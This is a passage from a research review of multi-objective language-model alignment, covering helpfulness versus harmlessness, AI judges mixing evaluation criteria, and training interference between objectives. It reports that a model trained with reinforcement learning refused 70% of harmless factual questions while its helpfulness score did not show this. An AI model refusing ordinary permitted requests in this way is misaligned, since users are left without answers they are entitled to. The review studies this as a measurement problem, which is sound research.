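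They copied the shared neurons' activations into a mixed model, first from a helpfulness model and then from a harmlessness model, to find out what these neurons do. The results were scored from +1, if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, to −1, if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons scored −0.50 and random neurons scored 0.375. On helpfulness tests, the scores barely differed, at −0.04 and 0.09. The evidence that the criteria compete for the same neurons comes mostly from the harmlessness tests.

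All of these models belong to the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and the problem may be smaller in larger models. Bai and colleagues found that multiplying the weight on harmlessness comparisons by ten reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

#### Preference vectors

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found the two criteria much more compatible using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged responses on both. Starting from one model, they used DPO to train a helpful version, and an unhelpful version on the same comparisons with the labels swapped. They subtracted the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's to get a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and obtained one for harmlessness in the same way.

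The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.38, 0.40 and 0.34 in three models, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. Adding both vectors to Llama 3.2 3B raised its average helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.39 and its average harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59. The researchers found mild trade-offs when they varied the amount of each vector in small steps.

Two criteria can conflict even when their parameters have a positive similarity. This could happen if the more helpful response in a pair was often also the less harmful one, even if the criteria disagreed sharply on a minority of requests. Parameter changes also reflect preferences imperfectly. Training on a set of labels and training on the same labels reversed produced changes with similarities of −0.47 to −0.71, when one might have expected −1.

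Reward scores can also hide a conflict. Liang and colleagues repeated the procedure with reinforcement learning in place of DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised helpfulness from 2.00 to 2.47 and harmlessness from 3.25 to 5.93. But when they asked the model harmless factual questions, it refused 70% of them, as judged by GPT-4o, up from 10% with DPO. Most users would call that unhelpful, yet the helpfulness score didn't reflect it, at least on the prompts used to measure the scores.

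#### Data, prompts or definitions

The prompts best explain the difference between these studies. Each criterion in Anthropic's data has its own type of prompt, and the types are easy to tell apart. Bai and colleagues built a detector that measures how unusual a conversation is compared with the helpfulness data. Given one conversation of each kind, it ranked the harmlessness one as more unusual about 85% of the time without seeing any harmlessness examples, and 94% of the time after seeing ten harmful prompts. They suggest that their preference models may have learned to identify the kind of data first and then score the response accordingly. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the criteria share their prompts, so a model can't use the prompt to tell which criterion applies.

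The way Anthropic collected the labels probably made the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness worse. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful response at each turn, so conversations became steadily more harmful and the data contained few examples of a good reply to a bad request. Bai and colleagues would have liked the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Such a reply could do well on both criteria, while a bare refusal does well only on harmlessness.

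How the criteria were defined explains less. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge some of their results, and told it that the criteria were independent and that a response could be helpful even if it contained harmful content. Under these instructions, full instructions for a robbery are both helpful and harmful, so the two criteria should still conflict on dangerous requests.

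None of the three studies changed one factor at a time, and they measured different things: accuracy on comparisons, activations inside reward models, and directions in parameter space. A cleaner test would have the same people judge helpfulness and harmlessness on both ordinary and dangerous requests, and would compare the two criteria separately for each kind of request. I expect them to agree on most ordinary requests and to conflict on dangerous ones.

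### Whether AI judges can score one criterion at a time

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, with a separate prompt for each criterion, but the score for one criterion may still reflect qualities that belong to another. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.3 70B lowered a summary's relevance score because the summary was disjointed, which is a fault of coherence.

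To measure how often this sort of thing happens, they propose CorrGap. It relies on texts that people have already scored on several criteria. Suppose we want to test a judge on factual consistency:

1. For each text, take its percentile rank on consistency and its average percentile rank on the other criteria, using the human scores. The difference between them is the text's gap. An inaccurate but beautifully written summary has a large gap.
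2. Among texts with the same human score for consistency, put the half with the larger gaps in one group and the rest in another.
3. In each group, correlate the judge's consistency scores with the human ones. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations:

$$\text{CorrGap} = \big|\,\text{corr}_{\text{small gap}} - \text{corr}_{\text{large gap}}\,\big|.$$

A judge influenced by good writing will make few mistakes when all of a text's qualities are similar, because the wrong criterion then gives nearly the right answer. It will do worse when those qualities differ widely. A judge that scores only consistency should do about equally well on both kinds of text. The texts are split within each human score because one group could otherwise contain a wider range of scores, which would itself affect the correlation.

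Li and Chaturvedi checked CorrGap on FactScore, which breaks a summary into small claims and compares each with the source. Style has little opportunity to affect FactScore, and its CorrGap of 5 to 6 points (hundredths of a correlation) was not statistically significant. Language models that wrote out their reasoning before scoring consistency had significant gaps of 12 to 22 points.

They then tested ten language models as judges of news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. Every model had a significant gap on at least some criteria. GPT-5.4 mini had the best overall combination of accuracy and independence, but its gap still averaged 15 points. Larger models usually agreed more with people but were not reliably more independent. When the models wrote out their reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B had an average gap of 18.3 points, compared with 16.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. The test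 did not include the strongest available judges, which may do better.

Telling the judge to ignore the other criteria barely changed the average gaps, which went from 18.3, 16.1 and 16.4 points for three models to 18.6, 16.3 and 16.1. A method called DimCheck deletes evidence that belongs to another criterion from the judge's written reasoning, then asks for a new score. It reduced the gaps to 16.4, 14.2 and 13.9 points with little change in accuracy.

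The test uses human scores as the standard, so it assumes that people can judge each criterion separately. In support of this assumption, Li and Chaturvedi report that annotators agreed about equally well in both groups of texts. This comparison would reveal a bias that affects some annotators more than others, but not one they all share, such as a tendency to trust fluent writing.

These results matter for multi-objective training with AI feedback. In Williams's study, for example, part of the correlation between principles may have come from the AI judge rather than the responses.

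### Interference during training

Even criteria that a perfect response could satisfy together may conflict while a model is learning. Lu and Jiang, whose covariance formula appeared in the section on fixed weights, call this cross-objective interference. They define it as one objective falling well below its peak while another improves.

Interference occurred in 19 of their 30 main training runs on mathematics problems, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. To check whether the other objectives caused the decline, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when it was trained on accuracy, conciseness and clarity with fixed weights. Accuracy fell from its peak in both cases, by 5.9 points when trained alone and 14.1 points when trained jointly.

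The effect also appeared outside mathematics. When a model was trained to write short programs that pass their tests, average length fell from 73 tokens to 19 and the pass rate fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. They became more faithful to the source because they contained little that could be wrong, but they covered almost none of its content.

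Accuracy and conciseness apparently don't conflict much among the best achievable responses, because most methods improved all three objectives on Qwen3-1.7B with the same rewards and training procedure. An invented example shows how the starting model can make this difference. In it, a problem has three possible solutions, scored on accuracy, conciseness and clarity with equal weights.

| Solution | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity | Total |
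|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Short and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Suppose each training step multiplies a solution's probability by $e^{\text{total}}$ and rescales. If the model never writes the short correct solution, training moves steadily towards the short wrong one. This is essentially Lu and Jiang's example with two kinds of response. If the model initially writes the short correct solution 1% of the time and the other two equally often, accuracy falls from about 50% to 34%, then recovers and reaches 94% after 20 steps. If it starts at 0.01% instead, accuracy after 20 steps is only 16%, even though the objectives are perfectly compatible in both cases.

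Lu and Jiang's convergence analysis is consistent with this, since one of their conditions for steady progress is that the model already gives the best response a substantial probability. They did not test whether this explains the difference between Qwen3 and Qwen2.5.

The covariance formula has a mixed record. It predicts that an objective will decline if responses with high totals tend to score badly on it. On a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts, and it fell slightly, by 0.04. On the mathematics problems, accuracy almost never had a negative covariance, yet it fell from a peak of 50% to 36%. Lu and Jiang explain that the formula describes a single small step and can't predict the result of many steps.

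#### How COVER works

Their remedy, COVER, tries to act before an objective declines. After each step, it measures how strongly each objective's scores covary with the training signal, meaning how much the step raises or lowers each response's probability. It keeps a running average $\bar c_i$ and compares it with a target $c_i^*$. If the average is too low, the weight goes up:

$$\log w_i \;\leftarrow\; \log w_i + \eta \max(0,\; c_i^* - \bar c_i).$$

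Here $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. COVER never lowers a weight directly, though raising one reduces the relative importance of the others. If every objective meets its target, COVER is the same as training on a fixed weighted sum.

When the target for accuracy was 0.40, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak instead of 14.9. Some of this gain came from giving up conciseness, which finished at 0.86 instead of 0.96. However, at targets of 0.20 or more the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, up to 74% of the total with the 0.40 target. A schedule that raised the weight without measuring anything might have worked as well. At a target of 0.15, COVER could respond to the covariance but did no better than fixed weights.

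COVER also failed to stop the collapse in the summarisation task. COVER seems to help when an objective declines slowly enough for the weights to adjust in time.

### What the usual criteria leave out

The four attributes in HelpSteer left 27% of the variance in helpfulness unexplained. Some of this is noise, but some may reflect criteria that annotators weren't asked to rate, such as how well a response suits the person it is for.

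Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaFeedback*, built a benchmark of 8,298 pairs of responses around 200 invented users, each with a profile covering details such as occupation, personality and habits. Human evaluators chose the response that suited the user better and was more helpful. The researchers then used a reward model to score every response on HelpSteer2's five attributes. None of the attributes correlated much with being chosen, and the researchers conclude that these attributes don't capture personalisation.

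Another result from the same paper makes this less convincing. Within pairs, the chosen response had the higher score on any given attribute 68% to 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation is low partly because it pools responses to different questions. Suppose scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1, and the chosen response always scores 0.2 more than its rival. The chosen response then has the higher score in every pair, but the correlation between score and being chosen is only 0.10.

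Length also explains some of the choices. In the easiest pairs for questions tailored to a user, one response was often personalised and the other generic. For these pairs, picking the more verbose response was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for picking the one with the higher helpfulness score.

Tao and colleagues provide better evidence for a missing criterion. They had language models predict the evaluators' choices with and without the user's profile. The predictions were consistently better with the profile, so the choices must have depended on the user as well as the response. The best model reached 80% accuracy with the profile. But the evaluators were judging on behalf of invented people, and real users might choose differently.

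A developer can't add suitability as an objective the way one might add correctness, because no single score for a response is right for every user. The developer could instead use a reward model that takes the user's profile as input, or find objectives that users weigh differently. The second option again requires estimating weights for individuals or groups.

### The evidence by criterion

The table leaves out whether a different set of criteria would fit the same preferences equally well, because none of these studies tested that.

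| Criteria | Ratings and choices | Training on both | Separate judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and correctness | Correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2 | Not tested | Doubtful, since the same annotators' errors probably affected both |
| Helpfulness and verbosity | Correlation of 0.06 in HelpSteer2 | Not tested | Not tested directly; annotators agreed moderately on verbosity |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Opposite choices on Anthropic's separate prompts | Small trade-offs with preference vectors from DPO; many needless refusals with reinforcement learning | Not tested on the same responses |
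| Accuracy and conciseness in mathematics | Not reported | Accuracy fell on Qwen2.5 models; both improved on Qwen3 with most methods | Not tested |
| Relevance, consistency, coherence and fluency of summaries | Not reported as pairs | Not tested | AI judges mixed them up; annotators seemed less affected |
| Suitability for the user and HelpSteer2's attributes | Little correlation overall, but each attribute favoured the chosen response in 68% to 74% of pairs | Not tested | Not tested |
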